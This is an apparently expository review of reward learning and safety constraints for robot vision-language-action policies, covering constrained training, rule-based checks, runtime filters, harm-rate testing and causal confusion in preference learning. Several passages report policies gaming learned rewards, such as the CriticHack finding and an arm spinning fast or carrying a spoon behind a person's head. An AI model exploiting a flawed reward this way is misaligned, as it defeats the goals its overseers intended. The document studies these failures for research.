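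Some of Robometer's results reflect its training on bad examples. In two sets of especially misleading failures, where the robot made the right movements without the right effect or put an object in the wrong place, Robometer scored few failed rollouts as high as the typical success, while VLAC-Cut scored half or more of them that high. Robometer also detected more than half of the cases in which a robot achieved something and then lost it, which resemble its reversed videos. Wrong destinations were harder to detect, and Robometer found at most half of them despite being among the best models at this. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a dropped object looks like a setback, but a neat placement on the wrong plate looks like progress to any model that doesn't check the instruction.

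GPT-6.1 Sol's results count against the position that Tian and colleagues defend. It is a general-purpose model without Robometer's specialised reward training, yet when it compared pairs of frames it caught more setbacks than Robometer, with fewer false alarms. The objection that broad pretraining might be enough looks stronger than it did when GPT-5 was the best available model. But the objection is not yet proven, because GPT-6.1 Sol still missed almost two thirds of the setbacks. A model that combined its general ability with training on many labelled failures might do better than either model, though nobody has published that comparison.

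Performance on recorded videos is also weak evidence of what happens when a policy trains hard to maximize the score. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training against Robometer increased wrong-object failures along with successes. RRM-Bench-1K is a limited test of safety because its reference score drops only when a robot loses progress on the task, so a robot that bangs a plate down in the right place gets full credit.

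## The case for safety limits outside the learned score

A reward model trained on more failures should score dangerous motions lower. Some researchers doubt that a lower score is enough, because a policy can make up the lost reward elsewhere, for instance by moving faster. They would treat harm as a constraint, a limit the policy must stay within however much reward it could gain by exceeding it. The learned score would then rank only the motions within that limit.

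### What a strike costs in seconds

Suppose a robot can hand someone a plate in two ways. Motion A takes 10 seconds and never hits anyone. Motion B takes 6 seconds but has a 1% chance of hitting someone. If the reward subtracts one point per second and $p$ points per strike, A scores −10 and B scores $-6 - 0.01p$ on average, so A scores higher only if $p$ exceeds 400. A robot trained with a penalty of 300 points, 50 times B's time penalty, would still choose B and hit someone in about one handover in a hundred.

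Raters' comparisons of videos are unlikely to establish how large the penalty for a strike should be. About 99 in 100 videos of B show a quick handover and no strike, and a rater who likes speed will prefer those to A. In the remaining video B hits someone, and every rater will prefer A. Suppose the reward model learns to score B 1 point above A when there is no strike. The two motions then break even only if B scores 99 points below A when it strikes someone. But the Bradley-Terry model already predicts that more than 99.99% of raters will choose A when the gap is 10. Its prediction for a gap of 99 is practically the same, so the raters' choices can't be used to distinguish the two gaps. With a gap of 10, B still scores $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 10 = 0.89$ points higher than A on average.

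A comparison also yields a winner when both rollouts are unacceptable. If one hits a person's arm and the other hits their head, the rater picks the one that hits the arm, and training raises its reward. Comparisons record only which rollout is better, so nothing in the data marks the winner as unacceptable. The same problem arises in the method Tian and colleagues describe, where the robot carries out the highest-scoring of several proposed actions. If every proposal ends in a collision, the robot still carries one out, whereas a constraint would reject them all and keep the robot still.

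### Ranking for safety and ranking for speed

In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how safety trades off against speed. They started from OpenVLA, an openly released VLA with seven billion parameters, and trained separate versions for safety, efficiency and task completion. The rankings used for training came from cost functions, not human ratings. A vision-language model split each task into stages, and GPT-4o wrote a cost function for each stage that penalised collisions in the safety version and path length in the efficiency version.

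The robot attempted each task five times, and the team scored every rollout with

$$R = 0.01\,R_{\text{self}} + 0.01\,R_{\text{ext}} + 2\,I_{\text{success}}, \qquad R_{\text{ext}} = \prod_i e^{-C_i}.$$

Here $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$, $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{self}}$ is the log-probability that the policy assigns to the rollout. The highest-scoring of the five rollouts became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Training then made the policy more likely to produce the preferred rollout and less likely to produce the rejected one, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model. For the real robot, the team reduced 75 attempts at 15 tasks to a preference set of 30 rollouts.

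| Training | Real: collisions | Real: steps | Real: success | Simulated: collisions | Simulated: steps | Simulated: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.33% | 142.32 | 34.61% | 66.50% | 72.68 | 27.50% |
| Aligned to safety | 29.84% | 146.11 | 54.31% | 46.00% | 74.49 | 37.00% |
| Aligned to efficiency | 58.45% | 125.79 | 51.67% | 57.50% | 64.92 | 38.50% |
| Aligned to task completion | 38.60% | 131.66 | 58.46% | 59.50% | 70.24 | 42.50% |

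The reported 37% reduction in collisions is the average of a 44% relative drop on the real robot and a 31% drop in simulation. Training for efficiency raised collisions by five points on the real robot, as expected if there is a trade-off between speed and safety, but lowered them by nine points in simulation. Chance could explain either change if the team ran a few hundred attempts per version, about as many as in its main evaluations.

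Training for task completion also cut collisions on the real robot, from 53% to 39%, although its cost functions didn't include them. A more competent robot presumably hits fewer things, so about three fifths of the safety version's reduction in collisions might have come from competence alone. The safety version's collision rate was nine points lower than the task-completion version's, but its success rate was four points lower and it took 14 more steps.

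For people who want constraints, it matters more that the safety version of GRAPE still collided in 30% of real attempts and 46% of simulated ones. Ranking five attempts at a task can't rule out collisions, because even the best of the five may include a collision. If the starting policy's simulated collision rate applied equally to every task, all five attempts would collide on about 13% of tasks, and GRAPE would train the robot to imitate a collision on those tasks.

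The scoring formula also gives success far more weight than avoiding collisions, and nobody seems to have chosen this ratio deliberately. $R_{\text{ext}}$ lies between 0 and 1 when the costs are positive, so the collision cost can change a rollout's score by at most 0.01, while success adds 2. The team says it picked the weights so that the three terms would contribute comparably, which seems inconsistent with the published formula. Similarly, in the sample code, approaching a grape from the wrong side carries a penalty of 1, but moving the gripper to an obstacle's exact position carries a penalty of only 0.1.

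### How a limit enters training

The usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each action can bring a cost as well as a reward. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, and $d$ for the limit. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Training can't easily search only among policies that meet the limit, so it attaches a price to the cost and adjusts the price as it goes. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the problem becomes

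$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

After each round of practice, the software updates the price with a small step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

If the robot exceeds the limit, harm becomes more expensive in the next round. If it stays below the limit, harm becomes cheaper.

In the plate example, suppose each strike has a cost of 1 and the limit is one strike per thousand handovers, so $d = 0.001$. With $\lambda$ at zero, the robot always uses the faster motion B and hits people at ten times the permitted rate, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ reaches 400 seconds per strike, the two motions score equally, and above that the robot switches to A. The best policy that meets the limit uses B for one handover in ten, which gives a strike rate of $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$.

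The constraint therefore still implies a penalty for each strike, but the developer now chooses an acceptable rate of harm instead of deciding how many seconds saved would offset an injury. This matters when circumstances change. If a new kitchen layout let B save eight seconds instead of four, a fixed penalty of 500 would no longer deter the robot from using B, whereas the multiplier would rise to 800.

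The example also shows two weaknesses. Because the limit applies to an average, the robot has an incentive to use its full allowance of strikes. The penalty weight $\lambda$ also tends to swing, because the robot chooses B every time when $\lambda$ is slightly below 400 and A every time when it is slightly above.

### A household robot with a budget of violations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a VLA for a mobile robot with an arm. In simulated homes, the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in sequence. The team defined five kinds of violation:

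- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see
- damaging fragile things near the target
- knocking over something precariously placed, such as a knife on a table's edge
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The simulator counts the violations, each of which adds 1 to the cost, so no human raters are involved. The table's second row is FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone, and the third is FLaRe with the violations subtracted from the reward at a fixed rate.

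| Training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Practice for success | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Practice with a fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

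Training for task success alone tripled the safety cost of fetching compared with imitation. This is a good reason to worry about optimising a score that omits harm. SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was about three percentage points higher on average. SafeVLA also tested several fixed penalties on one task, and none that kept the cost within the limit achieved as high a success rate as the adjustable multiplier.

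SafeVLA's cost also stayed low in scenes with unfamiliar goals, where hardly any attempt succeeded. It averaged 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. According to the team, the robot tended to stop exploring after a while instead of bumping into things.

These results depend heavily on what the robot encountered in training. When the team trained it in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, its cost on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than the fixed penalty's 4.8. Changing the colours in the scene also raised the cost of fetching to 15.3. A constraint limits the expected cost in the training environment, but there is no guarantee that the limit holds in scenes that look different. The team also ran the policy on a real two-armed robot and reports that it avoided obstacles, but gives no figures.

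The team set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost, which allows about 2.3 violations per attempt at the finding task. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it isn't based on anyone's judgement of how often a robot may touch a stove.

### Learning where the limit lies

SafeVLA's simulator knows the position of every object, so it can count violations exactly. A real robot has only its cameras and other sensors, so it needs a learned estimate of harm. *SafeDojo* (2026), from Peking University and four other institutions, trains one on simulated collisions. For each set of four tasks, the team used 1,500 recorded attempts, half of which included a collision. One network learned to predict the video that a series of actions would produce, and a second learned to predict the chance of contact at each step. The policy then practised inside the predicted videos, so its collisions caused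 no damage.

SafeDojo measures the collision risk of an imagined rollout as the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and sets the limit at 0.2. With a step size of 0.05, a batch with an average risk of 0.5 exceeds the limit by 0.3 and raises the multiplier by $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$. In simulated tests with an obstacle near the target object, SafeDojo completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best alternative. When obstacles were along the robot's path, an arrangement absent from training, it roughly matched the best method that practised directly in the simulator. On a real Franka arm, it had the best average over five tasks without using any recordings of real collisions.

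SafeDojo scores each rollout's cost relative to the 15 others in its batch. If all 16 hit the obstacle, the mildest collision still gets credit for safety, just as the blow to the arm wins the rater's comparison. With SafeDojo, however, the average cost stays above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising and the developer can see that the policy has failed to meet the limit.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object to limiting an average in the first place. They define a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive when state $s$ is safe and negative when it is not, and evaluate a state by the worst margin that lies ahead:

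$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t).$$

The minimum picks out the worst moment, the maximum assumes that the robot acts as safely as it can from now on, and $\gamma$ discounts later moments. If the safest continuation has margins of 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6, the average is 0.3 but $V$ is negative. $V$ is also already negative when a robot is swinging a knife too fast to stop before it reaches someone.

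A critic learns to estimate this safety value for each action. Where the estimate is above a small buffer, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training ignores the task reward and pushes the policy towards actions with a higher safety value, so speed can't make up for a low safety estimate.

ShieldVLA learns the margin from one yes-or-no label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. A vision-language model rates every frame from 0 to 1 on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has. Tayal and Nambi combine the ratings with hand-chosen weights, then fit a logistic curve that predicts from the total whether the frame comes from an unsafe episode. The margin is zero where the predicted probability is 50%, after adjusting for how common each label is. This reduces the labelling work, since a person could give each episode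 a single label. But harmless frames from an unsafe episode also get the unsafe label, and the 50% boundary depends on how the curve was fitted rather than on how much risk people would accept.

The table gives results for three of the five simulated environments, with 200 attempts per method in each. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot completes the task without any violations.

| Method | Home navigation: success | Cost | Home fetching: success | Cost | Arm reaching: success | Cost |
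|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 45% | 13.2 | 15% | 14.1 | 10% | 45.0 |
| SafeVLA's method | 59% | 1.8 | 34% | 9.0 | 34% | 13.4 |
| VisionCBF | 24% | 1.2 | 18% | 6.3 | 29% | 6.8 |
| ShieldVLA | 68% | 1.4 | 49% | 5.5 | 45% | 3.5 |

Tayal and Nambi report a 57% lower cost than SafeVLA on average. Their published figures give 55% when the costs of all five environments are added up, or 47% when the five reductions are averaged, so the improvement is large either way. On a wheeled robot, they kept the same critic but replaced the switch between task and safety with an adjustable penalty. Success fell from 54% to 33% and cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8, so the switch itself seems to help. Even with the switch, the arm reached its target without a violation in fewer than half of its attempts.

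Human preferences can shape a constraint more directly. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji and colleagues (2025) train AI systems that answer questions about images, using separate preferences for helpfulness and safety in a constrained optimization problem. Safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%, so the constraint did not make the answers less useful. For a robot, comparisons of distances like those used to train calibrated features might provide a similar safety measure, but someone would still have to decide which distances are unacceptable.

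### Rules for force, tilt and displacement

Some limits need no learning because an engineer can write them down. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. Signal temporal logic applies such rules to measurements and also gives the margin by which a rollout kept or broke each one. For the rule "contact force always stays at or below 200 newtons", the margin is

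$$\rho = \min_t\,(200 - F_t),$$

where $F_t$ is the force at time $t$. A peak of 150 newtons gives a margin of 50, a peak of 201 gives −1 and a peak of 500 gives −300.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of this kind to check VLAs on two existing simulated benchmarks. Its eight families of rules cover contact forces, the tilt and slipping of held objects, the movement of neighbouring objects, and strain or self-collision in the arm. The thresholds are set independently of the tested policies, using safety standards, hardware limits and similar references. To compare violations measured in different units, the benchmark divides the size of each violation by a fixed scale and caps the result at 1. The scale for the 200-newton limit is also 200 newtons, so a peak of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and a peak of 500 scores 1.

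Fifteen tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks but broke a safety rule in 18–28% of attempts. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of successful attempts broke at least one. Policies that succeeded more often weren't reliably safer. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA but kept all the rules less often (72.0% against 77.4%). The rules are strict enough that pushing a neighbouring object 6 millimetres is a violation, and the scenes contain no people, so these figures don't measure how often a robot would hurt somebody.

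Rules can also provide training labels. Fan and colleagues labelled rollouts as safe or unsafe and trained the VLA π0.5 to prefer the safe ones, which raised the share of safe attempts on one set of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%. This was ordinary preference training with reliable labels, and about 9% of attempts were still unsafe.

### Filters between the policy and the motors

A runtime filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out, so it can limit a policy whose training ignored safety. A common design uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter allows $h$ to shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its current value.

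For a gripper that must stay 10 centimetres away from a person, $h$ could be the distance between them minus 10 centimetres. With a proportionality constant of 1 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 30 centimetres per second when it is 40 centimetres away and up to 5 centimetres per second when it is 15 centimetres away. At 10 centimetres, it may not move any closer. If the policy's action would exceed this limit, the filter changes the action just enough to comply.

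*VLSA* (2025) adds a layer like this to existing VLAs without retraining them. The paper argues that reinforcement learning alone usually leaves safety as a soft objective, and that retraining is expensive. The SafeDojo team objects that barrier functions require precise geometry and well-calibrated cameras, which a robot in an ordinary home won't have. A filter that misjudges a hand's position by 10 centimetres would permit contact in the example above. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, contrasts filters with constrained training, which handles the task and its safety requirements in one objective. A developer could use both, with the filter blocking unsafe actions that training failed to prevent.

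### What 300 clean trials prove

Whichever method a developer uses, somebody has to check that the robot meets its limit, and serious harm should be too rare to show up in most tests. If the chance of harm in one trial is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this equals 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

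Zero harms in 300 trials show only that the rate of harm is probably below 1%. Motion B, which strikes someone 1% of the time, would produce no strikes in about 5% of 300-trial tests. At a 1% strike rate, a robot that makes 100 handovers a day would hit someone about once a day on average.

Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. FPL and Robometer used 20 rollouts per method on each task, and 20 rollouts without harm are compatible with a harm rate as high as about 14%. Lowering that upper bound to one in 100,000 would require 300,000 handovers without harm. At ten seconds each, these would take one robot 35 days of continuous operation, not counting the time to reset the scene. In principle, any change to the policy would require a new test.

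Rare harm is a problem for constrained training too, because the multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the harm observed in training. A batch of 16 handovers with motion B has an 85% chance of containing no strikes, in which case $\lambda$ falls. A batch with a strike raises it sharply. The multiplier is right on average, but only over many batches.

Developers can get around this by limiting something that happens more often than the harm itself. Every handover has a closest distance and a peak force, so 300 handovers give 300 measurements of each. If the gripper came within 2 centimetres of a hand in 12 of them, the developer has reason to worry even if nobody was hurt. SafeDojo's contact probabilities and the margins in temporal-logic rules both provide this more frequent signal. This approach relies on an assumption about how near misses relate to injuries, which trials without injuries can't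 confirm.

### When limits get in the way

Critics of constraints argue that open-ended tasks don't come with a list of things that must not happen. Even the short list in SafeVLA-Bench needs exceptions. The limit on tilting a held object makes sense when the robot carries a cup, but the robot has to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack. Fan and colleagues handle this with tags that switch rules off for certain kinds of task. If a task combines two activities, a tag for one switches the rule off for the whole attempt, so the check can miss a spill during the other. The rules also don't cover heat, actual spills, closeness to people or which way a knife points. A rater or an operator can object to behaviour that no rule covers.

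Limits can also stop a robot from doing its task. The surest way to avoid harm is to do nothing, so a limit of zero on any cost that the robot can't entirely avoid while working leaves it standing still. VisionCBF had the lowest cost in home navigation but completed only 24% of attempts safely, fewer than the policy with no safety training. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the graded margin with a simple collision signal, the reaching arm's cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but its success rate fell from 45% to 25%. They explain that the robot switched to safety too early and stayed out of places where it could have worked safely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that halving their limit could slightly reduce success.

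This loss isn't inevitable, as SafeVLA increased task success and reduced unsafe behaviour compared with training for success alone. But much of that unsafe behaviour was clumsiness, such as repeated collisions in corners, which doesn't help a robot complete its task. When the dangerous motion is the faster one, as in the plate example, a safety limit will slow the robot down.

A further objection is that the limit can itself depend on a learned estimate. In SafeDojo and ShieldVLA, a network estimates the harm, and it can miss a collision just as a reward model can, in which case the constraint never takes effect. Supporters can reply that judging how hard the gripper pressed is a narrower task than judging how good the rollout was, and that a force sensor can sometimes measure the force directly. This reply works better for contact than for harms that no sensor measures.

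Someone also has to set the safety limit, and most limits so far have been chosen for convenience, such as a fifth of another method's cost, an average contact probability of 0.2, or a boundary where a fitted curve crosses 50%. A limit that people could debate would be something like one strike per thousand handovers. In a home with 100 handovers a day, that permits a strike every ten days, and few families would agree to it if it were described that way.

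## Does the reward model learn the reason for a preference?

Suppose raters prefer rollouts in which a robot sets plates down gently, and the gentle rollouts also happen to be the slow ones. A reward model could learn to reward either gentleness or slowness and predict the raters' choices equally well. Supporters of learning from comparisons argue that enough comparisons will reveal what people care about, because raters will eventually compare a gentle, quick rollout with a rough, slow one. Critics reply that many explanations fit the same choices, and that a model can learn the wrong one without anybody noticing.

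Causal confusion occurs when a reward model relies on a feature that accompanied the preferred rollouts but was not the reason for the preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one blue, and the rater always prefers the rollout with the large box. A model that rewards red makes no errors in training, but it gives a higher reward to a small red box than to a large blue one.

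The Bradley-Terry loss can be the same under each of these explanations. Let the reward be $w_s$ for a large box plus $w_c$ for a red one. The two rollouts then differ in reward by $w_s + w_c$, and the loss depends only on that sum. Weights $(w_s, w_c)$ of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all predict the rater's choice with probability $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$. After the colours are swapped, the difference becomes $w_s - w_c$, which is 3, −3 and 0 respectively.

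The weights the model learns depend on how strongly each feature is represented in its input. If the difference in colour is twice as large in the input as the difference in size, gradient descent from zero gives colour twice the weight. For a total gap of 3, the weights are 0.6 for size and 1.2 for colour. Swapping the colours changes the gap to $0.6 - 2 \times 1.2 = -1.8$, so the model gives the large box a 14% chance of being preferred.

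Adding a thousand more comparisons of large red boxes with small blue ones would not reduce the problem. Real data is rarely so tidy, and a few large boxes will be blue. But if only 1% of the pairs break the pattern, a model that uses only colour still predicts 99% of held-out comparisons correctly, which would satisfy most developers.

### A spinning arm and a spoon behind the head

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a reward model can learn the wrong reason for a preference even when the rater never makes a mistake. The team used simulated robot tasks with known reward formulas. To get rollouts of varying quality, they took a policy trained on the formula and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. A program used the formula to compare every pair of 324 rollouts, which gave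 52,326 preferences. The team fitted a reward model to these preferences, trained a new policy on the learned reward, and measured how often that policy succeeded.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

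In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the poor policy than for the good one (277 against 124 in feeding), so the policies didn't fail for lack of training.

In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and on the effort used. The reward model also received joint angles, the target's coordinates and the speed of each joint, which are distractor features, or inputs that have no bearing on the preference. High joint speed went with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the new policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Removing the distractors improved performance drastically.

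Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, where the feature the reward model got wrong was relevant to the task. Nearly every training rollout brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so moving further in that direction had nearly always been an improvement. The reward model learned to reward the signed difference in position instead of the distance, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

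Tien and colleagues conclude that more comparisons don't solve the problem, but I find their feeding results more encouraging than that. Success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60% as the number of comparisons went from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326. Success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%, and success at scratching never exceeded 2%. On a simulated running robot, the larger datasets largely fixed the learned reward. The researchers attribute this to the true reward depending almost entirely on forward speed.

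Reward models seem able to learn a simple reason from comparisons, but they have trouble learning a complicated one. For example, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, away from its previous contact point and without too much force. The reward model had all the measurements it needed to learn this rule, but it still failed with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when the team added an input recording whether a scratch had happened.

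The team also tried collecting new comparisons as the robot learned. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons that involved ten new rollouts from the latest policy. The reward model still predicted held-out preferences very well, but the policy continued to perform poorly. Inconsistent raters made the policy worse. A simulated rater's occasional errors affected under 3% of the pairs but badly damaged the policy, while test accuracy stayed high.

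### Making the stated reason do the explaining

If the choice alone is ambiguous, a rater could also give a reason for it. FPL's named criteria already provide part of that reason, since they show in what respect one rollout was better. ReCouPLe, proposed by Hwang and colleagues, uses a short sentence such as "because the cube is larger" to restrict what the reward model can learn from the comparison.

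A language model, which stays fixed throughout, turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. A trainable network turns a rollout into a vector $\phi$ of the same length, and the reward is the inner product $r = \phi \cdot \theta$. ReCouPLe then splits the rollout's vector into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

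The reward splits in the same way, into $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel} \cdot \theta$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp} \cdot \theta$. Only $r_{\parallel}$ is supposed to account for the preference. For a preferred rollout A and a rejected rollout B, the two main losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\parallel}(A) - r_{\parallel}(B)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{eq}} = \big(r_{\perp}(A) - r_{\perp}(B)\big)^2.$$

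The reason loss applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the reason's share of the reward. The equality loss pushes the remaining parts of the two rewards to be equal.

A two-dimensional example shows how the two losses act on a confused model. Let $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$. The rollout with the large red box has $\phi = (1, 4)$ and the one with the small blue box has $\phi = (1, 1)$. Their rewards are 3.2 and 1.4, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts the right choice with probability 0.86, which leaves little error to correct. But $r_{\parallel}$ is 0.8 for both rollouts, and the gap of 1.8 comes entirely from $r_{\perp}$. The reason loss is therefore 0.69, the value for a predicted probability of 0.5, and the equality loss is $1.8^2 = 3.24$. To reduce both losses, training has to move the rollouts apart along the reason's direction and closer together along the other.

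Demanding equality is too strict when rollouts differ in several ways that matter. A softer version replaces the equality loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ineq}} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta r_{\parallel} - \Delta r_{\perp}\big) - \log \sigma\big(\Delta r_{\parallel} + \Delta r_{\perp}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ means A's value minus B's. The first part asks the stated reason to account for more of the gap than everything else does, and the second is the ordinary loss on the total reward. Both versions also include a penalty that applies when $r_{\parallel}$ exceeds a set fraction of the reward's overall size, which stops the model from squeezing everything into the reason's direction.

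These formulas don't require the direction $\psi$ to represent size. If the robot saw only large red boxes and small blue ones, the network could represent redness along $\psi$ and still satisfy every loss. In the experiments, the same reason recurs across tasks in which the colours are reversed. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick or pull it, and blue when it has to place or push it. This rules out redness as a common meaning for "larger", although a network that can recognise the task might still learn a separate colour rule for each one. The comparisons across several tasks therefore already contain the evidence that size matters, and the reason helps the model to find it.

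### How much the reasons helped

Hwang and colleagues tested whether the reward model learns the reason for a preference in two robot simulators. In ManiSkill, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the test swapped the colours. The reward model received either a list of measurements, including each cube's size and colour, or camera images. In Meta-World, the robot pushed a puck against a background whose colour was correlated with which rollouts were preferred, and the test swapped the backgrounds. In a separate Meta-World test, the robot had to pick up and place a puck with no wall in the way, a task absent from training.

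The figures below are the share of test comparisons the model predicted correctly, averaged over the tasks in each test. Guessing would give 50%, so a score well below that means the model was following the wrong feature. "Reason as extra score" adapts an earlier method. It trains the model to predict how well a rollout matches the reason but doesn't stop other features from explaining the choice.

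| Reward model | Cubes, measurements | Cubes, images | Backgrounds swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, each task alone | 81% | 32% | 17% | – |
| Comparisons, all tasks together | 86% | 71% | 30% | 55% |
| Reason as extra score | 85% | 89% | – | 55% |
| ReCouPLe, equality version | 88% | 99% | 74% | 66% |
| ReCouPLe, softer version | 82% | 99% | 85% | 63% |

The reasons made a large difference with images, where colour is easy to notice, but hardly mattered with measurements, where the softer version did worse than comparisons alone. The advantage was clearer when the team trained on only two tasks, picking and placing. The equality version then scored 82% and 94% with swapped colours, against 60% and 82% for comparisons alone. The 11-point lead on the new task is based on 100 test pairs, so it is encouraging but not much more. Policies trained on the learned rewards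 showed a similar pattern.

In the two-task experiment, 200 comparisons per task with reasons worked about as well as 2,000 without. Accuracy with swapped colours was 73% for picking and 75% for placing with 200 comparisons and reasons, and 69% and 77% with 2,000 comparisons and no reasons. With both 2,000 comparisons and reasons, it rose to 91% and 92%. Raters wouldn't need to explain every choice, since accuracy on picking was 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, compared with 82% when all of them did.

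None of the reasons came from people, though, and neither did the preferences. For the cubes, every comparison carried the same template sentence, or one of 16 paraphrases in a test of varied wording (which did no harm to the equality version). For Meta-World, a program looked at the terms of the simulator's reward formula and drew a reason with a probability that depended on how much each term favoured the preferred rollout:

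$$P(\text{reason } j) = \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_k}}.$$

If a firmer grip contributed 2 points to the gap and progress towards the goal contributed 1, the program would cite the grip 73% of the time. This imitates a person who sometimes mentions a secondary factor, but not one who is vague or who cites a factor that didn't affect their preference. The team acknowledges that human reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, and hasn't tried the method on a physical robot.

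### Teaching the model where to look

Another remedy uses no explanations and instead changes the robot's vision. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that a small set of preferences is too little to learn both what to look at and how to score it. Their method, RAPL, uses all the human judgements to train the vision network.

A rater ranks three videos. RAPL takes the best video, $i$, as an anchor and trains the network so that the middle one, $j$, ends up closer to it than the worst one, $k$:

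$$P(j \text{ closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \sigma\big(d(i,k) - d(i,j)\big).$$

The distance $d$ comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to the frames of another so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. Once the network is trained, the reward for each moment of a new rollout is minus the difference between that moment and the frames it is matched to in a video of preferred behaviour. The robot gets a higher reward when it resembles the preferred video in the features the network learned from the rankings.

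In simulation, a robot arm had to push two rectangular blocks to a goal together, on a table that also held cubes of various colours. RAPL and ordinary preference learning both used 150 rankings from a simulated rater. RAPL's reward had a correlation of 0.61 with the true reward over the course of a video, compared with 0.26 for ordinary preference learning. Maps of what influenced each network, made on a simpler version of the task, showed that ordinary preference learning did worse because it relied on irrelevant areas such as the arm and the background, while RAPL relied mostly on the blocks and the goal. Doubling the rankings to 300 made ordinary preference learning rely slightly more on the blocks.

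Unlike the ordinary reward model, RAPL had ten expert demonstrations to match against. That can't explain the whole difference, because other vision networks with the same demonstrations and matching rule led to success rates of about 10% or less, compared with about 70% for RAPL.

The hardware experiments used rankings from a real user, 20 per task. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by the edge, and pick up a fork by the handle and put it gently in a bowl. RAPL's reward then generated 200 more rankings for training the policy. In 15 trials per task, the share of motions the user approved of rose from 0.2 to 0.8 for the cup, from 0.4 to 0.7 for the bag and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the fork. Ordinary preference learning from the same 20 rankings reached 0.3 for the cup, 0.4 for the bag and 0.1 for the fork.

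These are useful gains from very little human effort. But RAPL still learns from rankings alone, so it couldn't solve the box example. If the best video always shows a red box and the worst a blue one, a network that sorts videos by colour satisfies the training objective.

### Asking a more revealing question

A single comparison of a large blue box with a small red one would distinguish between the two explanations, so perhaps the solution is to ask about that pair. Sadigh and colleagues' method already chooses the comparison that should rule out the most candidate rewards. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested whether choosing comparisons by rules like this helps against causal confusion.

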